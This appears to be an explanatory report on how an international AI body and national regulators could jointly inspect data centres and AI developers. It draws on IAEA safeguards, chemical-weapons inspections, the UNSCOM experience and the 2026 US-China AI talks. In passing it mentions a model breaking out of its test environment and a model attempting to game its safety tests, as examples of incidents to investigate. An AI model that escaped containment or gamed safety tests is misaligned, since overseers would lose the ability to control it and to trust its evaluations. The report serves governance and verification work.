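# Joint inspections and investigations of AI by an international body and national regulators

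## What a joint inspection of AI would involve

In a joint inspection of AI, an international AI body and a national regulator would examine a data centre, an AI model or a developer's records, each with its own duties. An international AI body is an organisation that states create by treaty and give some power to check how governments or companies develop AI. A national regulator is the state agency with legal powers over AI developers or users in its territory. No treaty has yet created such an international body, so most of the evidence on how the two could divide the work comes from older regimes: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention; and civil aviation.

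The reason to inspect is that the parties to an agreement distrust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that states may need agreements on AI to reduce catastrophic risks, and that such agreements need verification. It defines verification as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

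A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulties. Suppose a treaty forbids training any AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations unless the international body has approved the run. A company declares a smaller run, on 20,000 chips over 90 days. Four inspectors from the international body arrive at the data centre with two officials from the national regulator. The guards admit the officials, who have a right of entry under domestic law, but keep the inspectors at the gate while the company calls a lawyer. When the inspectors are let in, they ask to repeat part of the training themselves. The company objects that anyone with that access could copy the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The regulator offers to run the test and share the result. By evening the regulator is satisfied, but the inspectors have counted more chips than the company declared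 and want to return.

A treaty on joint inspections would need rules on who may enter, who runs the tests, who sees the results and who decides what they mean. States could agree on one of these points without agreeing on the others. The host state (where the inspection takes place) could admit foreign inspectors everywhere but withhold the raw logs, or hand over all the data but let only its own regulator decide what the results mean.

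### Inspection, investigation, testing and audit

An inspection is an examination of a site, system or record to check whether declarations are true or rules are being followed. An investigation is an inquiry into a particular suspected breach or harmful event. The practical difference is how much the visitors know beforehand. Inspectors of a declared training run arrive with a list of claims and can leave once they have confirmed them. Investigators of a model that broke out of its test environment cannot tell at the outset which records will matter, so they need wider access from a company with more to lose. The extra chips in the hypothetical case could turn an inspection into an investigation within an afternoon.

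Existing inspectorates also classify inspections by what triggers them. A routine inspection checks a declared site under standing rules. The IAEA seeks a further visit, called a special inspection, when the information it has is not enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand a short-notice inspection of another, called a challenge inspection.

Voluntary testing differs from inspection, even when a government does it, because the developer's participation is optional. A testing institute can learn a great deal from the access a developer grants, but it has no legal recourse if the developer refuses. In a private audit, a firm or non-profit organisation examines the developer under a contract, and the developer usually has a say in the scope and in what becomes public. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) discussed the subject in September 2026, just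 after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. This report counts evaluators admitted on a company's promise as auditors, not inspectors, however well they do the work.

An inspection by a public authority differs from an audit in that the company has a legal duty to submit to it, however deep the examination goes. An audit may go much deeper than an inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scale of four assurance levels that Miles Brundage and colleagues drew up for AI auditing. The top level includes short-notice visits to facilities, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring meant to catch active deception, which is more than many official inspectors could ask for. Brundage and colleagues call such levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

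### What inspectors could examine

Inspectors can estimate the computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Assume that each chip in the hypothetical data centre can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that. Then 20,000 chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit of 10^26. If the data centre holds 40,000 chips, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, which is over the limit. This limit is realistic, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a model.

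The count leaves open what the additional chips were doing. They might have been training the declared model, training a second one, or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence:

- Chips and power use set an upper bound on the computation a site could have performed. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts together with its share of servers and cooling, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts, and a meter reading of 56 calls for an explanation.
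- Training logs, the time-stamped records of a run, can show which chips worked on which model, for how long and with what data, provided that the logs are genuine.
- Model weights can show whether the model on the company's servers is the one that the logs describe. They are also the thing a thief would want.
- A model's behaviour under test can show what it is able to do, such as finding flaws in software. A test that fails to bring out an ability is weak proof that the model lacks it.
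- Incident records (alerts, access logs, internal reports) can show what happened, when the staff noticed and whether the company told its regulator in time.

Logs are easy to forge if nobody checks them against anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore provides for in-person inspectors and for reruns of declared workloads, which the treaty's technical body would coordinate. For a rerun, developers could save copies of the weights at intervals during training. The inspectors would then choose a stretch between two copies, load the earlier copy and the data that the log lists for that stretch, repeat the computation and compare the result with the later copy. A close match supports the log for that stretch, while a clear mismatch means that the data, the code or the saved copies are not what the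 company declared. Small differences prove little, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so both sides would have to agree on a tolerance beforehand. Repeating one day out of 90 on the same hardware takes about 1 per cent of the original computation, which a company might accept, but somebody also has to load the weights, which is a harder problem.

Belfield describes a check that exposes far less. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges, which are like small puzzles, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return the solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Belfield also proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuing, anonymised usage reports, and that regulators later be allowed to inspect the sites to check that the chips match the reports and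 that no one has tampered with the chips. These are proposals for domestic regulation, but an international body could use the same reports if the host state shared them.

The methods above are for sites that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds ways to find what a state or company has not declared. Satellite and infrared images and equipment suppliers' paperwork could help to reveal a hidden data centre. For a declared data centre, the paper adopts the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, including during construction, in case it contains a room for undeclared machines. Tamper-evident cameras could then monitor the chips between visits. The paper also warns that developers are increasingly able to spread training over many smaller clusters, so inspecting any single building reveals less.

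*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, because more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for ideal technical tools that do not exist yet. In August, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported that a small group of engineers was still working on these tools. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged that they were not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but the draft treaty contains much the same fallback. If its technical body cannot be sure what the chips are doing,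 the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or some other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

So "deployable now" fairly describes counting chips and reading meters, but it overstates how ready inspectors are to establish what a running data centre is computing without exposing the model. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on training would need to know that most. The notes to the draft treaty compare its approach to American meat inspection, where a plant may not slaughter unless government inspectors are on the premises. A similar permanent presence at data centres would fill the gaps between visits, but it would require a great many inspectors.

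### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no worldwide body has the legal power to enter a data centre and inspect an AI system. Several institutions do part of this work.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Both have technical staff, but their access to models depends on the developers' consent. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest to an international inspector, because it can demand documents about general-purpose AI models (models able to do many kinds of task) and evaluate the models. Its authority comes from EU law and covers companies that offer models in the EU market. It has no mandate to check whether the United States or China is keeping a promise.

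The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers experts to summarise research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a regular meeting. Neither has inspectors or a right of entry. A treaty agency is still a proposal, but more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call that includes creating one, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr.

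The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from the two governments' announcements, and neither passage provides for inspection. The passages are nearly identical apart from their terms for AI and the timing of a further exchange. The American one, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and promises the exchange by November. The Chinese one uses "AI" and promises the exchange in November.

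The subject did not come up in the previews of that exchange either. A Chinese commentary account, in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the talks to cover a common grading of AI risks, rules for notifying incidents, and a larger place for AI in multilateral exchanges. It came closest to enforcement in arguing that failure to report an incident should have consequences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that even for the incident channel, public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

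Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in written statements from the talks. At the end of the month, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Besides this vagueness, an international inspectorate would have to overcome resistance from the United States, which Trump said opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA.

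The follow-up round of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place that day or what resulted. Under the terms announced in September, a government that receives an alert about an AI incident in the other country must rely on the sender's account, because it has no agreed right to send anyone to investigate.

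## The host state's part: legal entry, escorts and protected secrets

Under ordinary international law, the guards in the hypothetical case were right to let the national officials in and stop the international inspectors. A state's officials may use their powers only on its own territory, unless another state agrees to have them. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave the best-known statement of this rule in 1927, in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”*. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing several Turks, and Turkey had prosecuted a French officer. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it. It added that this does not in itself stop a state from trying cases at home about events abroad.

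Enforcement jurisdiction is the legal term for the power to carry out official acts in a territory. If a company based in one country trains a model in another, the first country could fine the company for the training run and order its head office to hand over records, but it could not send officials into the foreign data centre. An international AI body would have even less power, because it would have no territory, courts or market of its own. Its inspectors would have only the powers that states gave them.

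The UN Security Council offers one way to inspect a state that refuses, because UN members have agreed in advance to obey its binding decisions. The Council used that power to send inspectors into Iraq in 1991. The same power is a poor basis for inspecting AI, because the United States and China are permanent members and either could veto the decision.

### Consent in three layers

A state normally consents to inspections in a treaty, then in a national statute, and finally in an agreement for the particular facility.

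A treaty is a promise to other states that binds the government, but in countries such as Britain and Australia it gives nobody a right to enter a private company's building until parliament passes a law. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, for example, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities and must take the steps that inspectors need to do their job. Australia's parliament passed a law giving a right of entry for chemical weapons inspections in February 1994, more than three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so the right was in place before inspections began.

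The facility agreement settles practical details that would otherwise cause arguments when inspectors arrive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) describes how the agency negotiates a "facility attachment" for each nuclear site from a model text for that type of plant. The attachment covers the number and kind of routine inspections, what inspectors do during them, where cameras and seals go, who pays for what, and which language the escorts and inspectors will speak. A version for data centres could list the halls open to inspectors, the logs the operator must keep, and the devices inspectors may connect to the network.

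In the hypothetical case, the host state had signed a treaty, but the company's lawyer could find no domestic law that obliged the guards to open the gate.

### A chemical weapons inspection in Britain

Chemical plants have been inspected under this arrangement for almost 30 years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to plants that handle chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and each member state designates a national authority to deal with the inspectors. Britain's is an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The UK government's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out the office's duties from the first phone call to the final report.

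Before the OPCW chooses a site, the authority's officials visit plants that have newly passed certain production thresholds and explain what the law requires. When the OPCW announces an inspection, the officials telephone the company at once, then confirm in writing who is coming, when, and what the inspectors want to examine. For the most dangerous chemicals, the OPCW must give at least 24 hours' notice before its inspectors reach the country. For the least dangerous, it gives at least 120 hours' notice before they reach the plant.

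The escort usually consists of two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. They meet the inspectors, normally two to four people, at the airport. There they open the inspection mandate (the OPCW's written instructions to its team), look for the Director-General's signature, and check the inspectors' UN passports. The technical adviser and an inspector compare the equipment, which travels in sealed bags, with an OPCW-approved list. The inspectors must be at the plant within 12 hours of landing.

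At the plant the company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because they know little about the site beforehand. The inspectors then propose a plan and agree it with the company and the escorts. They walk through production areas, control rooms, laboratories and stores, and can ask to see locked or disused buildings. Afterwards they compare the company's declaration with its records of production, purchases, sales and waste. The inspectors do not operate the plant's equipment, and company staff take any samples while the inspectors and escorts watch. The escorts can ask for clarification on the company's behalf at any time, and they advise it on protecting its secrets. The inspectors have their own room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave.

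The inspectors write up their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company and the escorts can correct mistakes, point out sensitive business information and suggest changes, and the company must agree to the report's confidentiality marking. The escorts then check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and aren't taking documents without the company's consent. Back in The Hague, the team leader may still change the report after talking to supervisors. Britain can comment on the final version, although the UK government notes that it and the companies seldom suggest changes at that stage.

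The host state can comment on a bad result but cannot suppress it. If inspectors cannot confirm a declaration because records are missing or access was refused, they record an "uncertainty". Such findings are very rare, and they suggest to every other member state that Britain is breaking the Convention. The company may then face prosecution in Britain under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, either for failing to keep adequate records (section 22) or for not allowing enough access (section 25). The OPCW does not prosecute anyone, but its finding embarrasses the government and so gives it a reason to punish the company. An international AI body without police or courts would need some similar way to put pressure on companies through their governments.

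### Entry by consent or by warrant in Australia

Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as originally passed, a national inspector and an accompanying OPCW inspector may enter a declared facility if its operator consents. If the operator refuses, the national inspector applies to a magistrate for a warrant. The magistrate must be satisfied, on sworn information, that the inspection powers are reasonably necessary. The warrant names the national inspector responsible for carrying it out. It allows necessary and reasonable force, but the inspectors must normally announce themselves first and give the people inside a chance to let them in.

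Under the Act, an OPCW inspector who accompanies a national inspector is a "person assisting the national inspector". The OPCW inspector can therefore enter on the national inspector's warrant, but depends on the host state for access. If the national inspector falls ill, arrives late or decides not to ask for a warrant, the OPCW has a complaint against Australia under the Convention but cannot enter the building on its own authority. A treaty on AI that copied this model would need to set a deadline for the national regulator to appear and, if necessary, apply for a warrant.

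The inspectors may search the facility, take photographs and samples, and copy documents. They may also operate the site's equipment if the national inspector has reasonable grounds to believe that this will not damage it. The British guidance is stricter, as is the IAEA's model agreement, which forbids inspectors to operate a facility or direct its staff, so they have to ask the operator to carry out any operation they need. In a data centre, this rule would determine who types the commands. A company would want its own engineers to type them, and the inspectors would then need proof that the machine had run the commands they asked for.

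The Act also provides for a "joint inspection". When another state asks Australia to clear up a suspected breach without demanding a formal challenge inspection, Australian inspectors may visit the site with inspectors whom that state nominates. The OPCW need not take part, but the occupier has to agree, and no warrant is available if it refuses. Two governments with a channel for AI incidents but no international inspectorate could add a similar clause to their arrangement fairly easily, though it would work only with companies that wanted to clear their names.

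### Objecting to inspectors and accompanying them

A host state also has some say in who inspects it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency's Director General proposes each inspector by name and gives the person's qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to answer. If it objects, then or at any later time, the IAEA must propose somebody else. Most states write back only when they object, according to the IAEA's guide, and the agency treats silence as acceptance. The British government also accepts each OPCW inspector individually before the person takes part in an inspection.

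The right to object to inspectors would matter more for AI. A government might well refuse inspectors from a rival country. Many people with the skills to examine an advanced training run have also worked for one of a few developers, so a competitor has a fair reason to object to them. But a state could use a series of such reasons, each plausible on its own, to keep out everyone who might understand what they saw. The IAEA addresses this by letting its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, consider action when a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections.

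The state may send its own representatives with the inspectors, provided that this does not delay or otherwise impede them. A state that wants to do so must have people ready, because some visits come at very short notice. Many states have accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. Under it, inspectors who are already at a nuclear site can ask to see any other place on the site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

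### Managed access and its techniques

Under managed access, inspectors enter on agreed terms that let them answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. It limits what inspectors see, whereas a duty of confidentiality limits what they may repeat afterwards. In nuclear inspections, a state may use managed access to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial information.

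The UK government suggests these techniques to chemical companies:

- removing sensitive papers from offices that the inspectors will visit, if the papers have nothing to do with the inspection
- covering unrelated equipment, stores and displays
- logging off unrelated computer systems and switching off screens that show data
- letting only some of the inspectors into the most sensitive areas
- "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose, for example, one building, one filing cabinet or a selection of documents, and the company may edit unrelated secrets out of the documents.

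Nuclear sites protect secrets in other ways too. An operator may agree with inspectors on a fixed route that avoids certain equipment. At one site, security staff helped inspectors take photographs that left out sensitive objects, then went through the pictures with them. Elsewhere, the original photographs stay on site under an IAEA seal, so inspectors can return to them and would notice any tampering. Under the IAEA's model agreement, particularly sensitive design documents can also stay on the state's premises, where inspectors can study them without taking copies to Vienna.

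British companies are also warned not to cover things up routinely, because inspectors will become suspicious and ask for more, and the company must still prove that it is complying. In Australia, if a site has no facility agreement, inspectors must alter their plan as far as is justified to protect sensitive equipment, information and places "not related to chemical weapons". The test is therefore whether something is relevant to chemical weapons. This works well in a chemical plant, where a new drug and a tank of nerve-agent ingredients are usually separate objects, so the drug can be covered with a sheet.

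### Managed access to model weights

An AI developer's model weights may be both its most valuable secret and the main evidence in an inspection. Shielding the weights protects the company but stops inspectors from checking them directly. Inspectors could instead query the model under supervision, run computations on the company's premises or read redacted logs.

In a supervised query, the inspectors write a question, a company employee enters it, and both sides see the answer. If the model produces a working attack on a piece of software, the inspectors learn that it can do so, but not how the company trained it or whether it is the model the company declared. The company will want to limit the number of answers, because a rival with enough of them could train an imitation of the model.

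A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, could help inspectors establish which model they are testing. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills about two terabytes. A standard hash function reduces that file to 32 bytes, which would change if anyone altered a single weight. Inspectors could take the hash home without learning anything useful about the model, then compare it with the one from their next visit. A match would show that the two files are identical. To be sure the answers they get come from that file, the inspectors would also have to watch the company load it onto a machine both sides trusted.

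The main difficulty for computation on the premises, such as a rerun of part of the training, would be finding a computer that both sides trust. The weights never leave the building, but the company will fear that a computer brought by the inspectors secretly records them, while the inspectors will fear that the company has rigged its own. Both sides could examine a computer and then keep it under seal. The cameras that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes for the chips could watch this computer too, and security cameras are already standard in data centres.

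Even with a trustworthy machine, inspectors learn only about the parts of a run they repeat, and nothing about a second run in another building. If a company has falsified its logs for nine days of a 90-day run, and repeating a false day always exposes it, inspectors who choose five days at random have about a 42 per cent chance of catching the company. With 20 days the chance rises to about 91 per cent, but they must then repeat more than a fifth of the run.

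Redacted logs would reveal much less about the company's work. The company could black out the names of its data sets and its training settings, and leave the times, the number of chips and the amount of computation visible. Inspectors could add up the figures and compare the totals with the electricity meter readings. They could not tell what the company was training, or whether a blacked-out line hid a second model.

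Random selective access would make redaction harder to abuse. Before the visit, the company would give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of every line in the full log, with random characters added to each line beforehand so that nobody could guess its contents from the fingerprint. The inspectors would then pick some of the redacted lines at random for the company to reveal. The company could not rewrite those lines after learning the choice, because the fingerprints would no longer match. It could still have written a false log from the start, so the inspectors would also need the meter readings.

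*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using specially equipped chips to record and certify how much computation and data a training run used, how many parameters the model had, and whether the company had trained it on particular types of data. Investigators could also use these records to check a company's account of an incident, such as a model's attempt to game its safety tests. The paper acknowledges that the method reveals nothing about data centres without these chips.

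Governments and companies could also reduce what they need to hide from inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. They think the most promising way to verify every use of a model is to keep its weights at a few monitored locations, secured even against the developer's own staff. Inspectors would then have far fewer places to visit, though thieves would also know where to look for the weights.

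All these methods protect the weights better than the company's know-how. An escort who checks hard drives has a good chance of stopping two terabytes of weights from leaving the building, but a new training method may fit on one page, which an inspector can remember.

### The escort as helper and obstacle

The IAEA presents the escort mainly as a helper. National officials can translate, find the right engineer, get equipment through customs and explain to the company what the inspectors want. In one case the agency gave 24 hours' notice of a visit to a closed nuclear power station, but the notice arrived late in the working day, after the staff had gone home. The national authority arranged transport, contacted the plant's office in the capital and went to the site to help. Without the national officials, the inspectors might have found the gate locked even though nobody had acted in bad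 faith. The two sides later agreed that the IAEA would send such notices earlier in the day.

The same official can also hinder an inspection. An escort hears every question and sees which records the inspectors spend the most time on, so the host government soon learns what they suspect. Employees may speak less freely in front of someone from their own government. An escort can also delay the inspectors without refusing anything, by sending for a missing key or asking for another clarification.

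IAEA practice partly allows for this. The agency tells an operator its plans in advance only when doing so will not jeopardise the inspection. For instance, it may ask for a forklift, so that the operator can charge the battery, without explaining what the forklift is for. It reports its results and conclusions to the state, but does not normally share its own measurements with the operator or the national authority unless something seems wrong. Inspectors of an AI company could likewise ask for a certain number of chips and an engineer on Tuesday morning, and wait until the work began to name the stretch of training they wanted to repeat.

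Britain receives about ten OPCW inspections a year and reports few unresolved problems. This is encouraging, but the account is the government's own, and Britain says it wants the inspections to go smoothly. Its experience is therefore little guide to how escorts would behave if their government were hiding something. Even in easy cases, the British authority must satisfy the inspectors' legitimate requests, protect the company's confidential information and keep the inspectors within the limits of the Convention. These duties rarely conflict at most chemical plants, but they would conflict more often at an AI developer that its government regarded as a national asset.

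If the escort came from the national AI regulator, the company would also worry that the regulator might use what it saw for a case of its own. An escort from a separate national authority, as in Britain's chemical inspections, would reassure the company but might not understand the logs. Britain's solution of adding a technical adviser from another institution would probably work for AI too, if the adviser were bound to secrecy.

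### Iraq and the confidentiality of inspections

The rules so far protect the host from careless or curious inspectors. The UN inspections in Iraq raised a harder problem when a member state was accused of using the inspectorate to spy.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had been defeated and had little choice but to accept. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts whom governments lent to it and continued to pay, and the United States supplied a U-2 spy plane. Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment, so the inspectors came to depend on intelligence from member states. They also began listening to the radio traffic of the security units that they suspected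 of moving the evidence. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings might also reveal where he was.

Iraq had complained of spying for years. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as a senior UNSCOM inspector the previous August, made similar accusations. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any country, and American officials maintained that the eavesdropping had served the search for weapons. How far the United States went beyond that search is still disputed, but the accusations damaged UNSCOM regardless. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors left, and some of the targets belonged to the same security units. Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

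The Security Council replaced it a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until shortly before the invasion of March 2003. The UN now employed and paid the inspectors, so they no longer answered to a government at home. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them none in return. Both changes were sensible, and an AI inspectorate should adopt them. They could not rule out that a government would secretly recruit a UN employee or hide a transmitter in a donated instrument. Blix's rule also gave governments less reason to share what they knew.

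AI inspectors would collect information of military interest. For example, a description of a data centre's power supply, cooling and guards would help anyone planning to sabotage it. The IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except that it may give the Board of Governors, whose members are states, specific information the Board needs. If an AI body had a similar board, delegates from rival countries could lawfully read details of an inspection whenever a dispute reached the board, unless the treaty limited them to a summary.

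National law may not fill the gap. Under Australia's 1994 Act, officials, national inspectors and consultants face two years in prison if they disclose a company's affairs without authority. The Act does not list the OPCW's inspectors, who have their own immunities, among these people, and it does not make Australia liable for what they do. Under a similar law, if an international inspector leaked an AI developer's training method, the developer could be unable to sue anyone, and prosecutors unable to charge anyone. Before admitting inspectors, a developer would probably ask for a compensation fund, or at least for a promise that the international body would waive an inspector's immunity after a leak.

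## Checking a national regulator's findings independently

In the hypothetical case, the national regulator offered to run the disputed test itself and share the result. The international inspectors could trust the result, repeat the whole test, or check enough of the regulator's work to reach their own view. The IAEA has taken the third approach since the early 1970s. Its checks, known as safeguards, start from each state's own accounts of its nuclear material.

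The IAEA cannot simply trust those accounts, because it and the state guard against different threats. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, reports that experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that a national accounting system is meant to stop operators, individuals or groups inside the country from diverting material. The IAEA must also allow for the possibility that the state diverts the material itself, with its own employees keeping the accounts. An AI regulator could similarly be very good at catching companies that hide training runs, but its findings would not help other states if its own government had ordered the hidden run.

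### The division of labour in INFCIRC/153

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets out most of the division of labour between the IAEA and the state in four paragraphs. Paragraph 7 requires the state to maintain a system to account for and control its nuclear material, and requires the IAEA to verify the system's findings, partly through independent measurements and observations. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication of the state's work. Paragraph 32 lists what the system should contain, and paragraph 81 makes the system's quality one of the factors in deciding how much to inspect.

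Paragraphs 7 and 31 are in slight tension, since any independent measurement duplicates one the state has probably already made. As a compromise, the IAEA repeats only as much of the work as it needs to reach its own conclusion. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reads paragraph 7 as requiring the agency to reach its conclusions independently. An independent conclusion, in this sense, rests on evidence that the inspecting body can vouch for without relying on another authority's word.

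Suppose a national AI regulator reports that a data centre holds 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers. International inspectors could compare the count with purchase records and the electricity meter, then open some servers that they pick at random themselves. This would let them verify the finding without relying only on the regulator's word or repeating its work by opening all 2,500 servers.

Observing a national regulator's work is useful, but it falls short of verifying the regulator's findings. In the mid-1970s, the IAEA planned to observe national inspectors to judge whether a state's system was effective, but to rely on its own measurements to decide whether a significant amount of nuclear material was missing. Similarly, an international inspector who watches a regulator's engineer test an AI model can see whether the engineer is competent, but still has to trust the engineer's computer.

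Inspectors also need the regulator to report something they can test. Under paragraph 32, a state's system must provide measurements of the material it holds, estimates of their accuracy, regular stocktaking, and a procedure for handling shipments when the sender and receiver record different amounts. If an AI regulator reported only that a company "complies", inspectors would have little to verify. They could check much more if it reported a chip count, a meter reading and how it obtained each.

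### From declaration to conclusion

The full cycle is easiest to follow at a single plant, such as one that makes reactor fuel. Before any uranium arrives, the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant's layout, its capacity and the material's route through it. Inspectors may visit to check the description. The IAEA uses it to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones small and clearly defined enough for someone to measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays. The state also declares all its nuclear material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect.

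From then on, the operator records every receipt, shipment, measurement and correction, and keeps the records for at least five years. The state uses them to report changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of each month. It must also send a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If it believes that more than an agreed amount may have gone missing, it must report this without delay. The IAEA (1985) describes using these reports to keep a parallel set of accounts, which it compares with the records at the plant.

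IAEA inspectors check that the reports match the records and that the records match the material. They can make their own measurements, test the operator's instruments and obtain duplicate samples. They can also attach seals if the two sides have agreed to this. They normally give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, depending on the plant, but paragraph 84 of the model agreement lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections at random without notice.

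Comparing the accounts with the stock means subtracting one from the other. Suppose the plant begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 350. It should have 1,050 kilograms left, but the stocktaking finds 1,046. The difference of 4 kilograms is called "material unaccounted for". For sealed fuel assemblies and other items that inspectors can count, the IAEA normally expects no difference. Powder, liquids and scrap always produce one, because they have to be measured and no measurement is exact.

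Inspectors judge the difference against the likely measurement error. If the standard deviation of the result is 3 kilograms, a difference of 4 is unremarkable, but a difference of 10 is more than three standard deviations from zero and needs an explanation. A dishonest operator could steal a few kilograms a year and attribute the loss to measurement error. More accurate scales would make this harder, so the IAEA benefits when a state improves its own measurements.

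The IAEA tests the hypothesis that someone has diverted material. It assumes a small risk of diversion in every country, and compares this to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Most discrepancies turn out to be recording or measurement errors. Once the inspectors have explained them all, the agency can conclude with high confidence that nobody diverted material in the ways it considered. It sends the state a statement on each inspection and, after the stocktaking, its conclusions for each material balance area.

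If the discrepancies remain, the IAEA's Board of Governors can act without proof that anyone built a bomb. The agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown", and paragraph 19 lets the Board act on a finding that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because if inspectors could report only proven violations, a state would gain by keeping them uncertain. Under such a rule, inspectors who found 20,000 chips missing could report the shortage without first establishing what the chips had computed.

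### Lighter inspection for a better national system

Under paragraph 81, the IAEA considers several aspects of the state's system when it decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect:

- whether the plant operators are functionally independent of the system
- how far the state has put the measures in paragraph 32 into effect
- how promptly its reports arrive
- whether the reports agree with the IAEA's own verification
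- how much material is unaccounted for, and how accurately the state has measured it, as verified by the IAEA.

The last two depend on the IAEA's own checks, so a state has to go through inspections before it can earn lighter ones. The first would be awkward for many AI regulators, which would probably rely on the companies' engineers for much of their information.

The IAEA's mid-1970s article distinguishes two levels of national system. At level I, national officials check that operators can account for their material. At level II, they continuously verify that operators have actually done so, much as the IAEA would. When a state maintained level II in coordination with the IAEA, the agency's Board accepted that IAEA inspectors might detect only somewhat larger losses, and those inspectors would check the physical stock less often than the national officials did.

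The IAEA remained responsible for detecting diversion, and according to the article this responsibility "cannot be transferred". If the national system fell short of the agreed standard, the agency could increase its checks again, up to the level for states with a level I system. This arrangement is sensible for AI too, because the reduction in checks is easy to reverse. But by the article's own account, nobody had quantified how much a stricter national system improved the IAEA's own statements. The two sides settled the size of the reduction mainly by negotiation.

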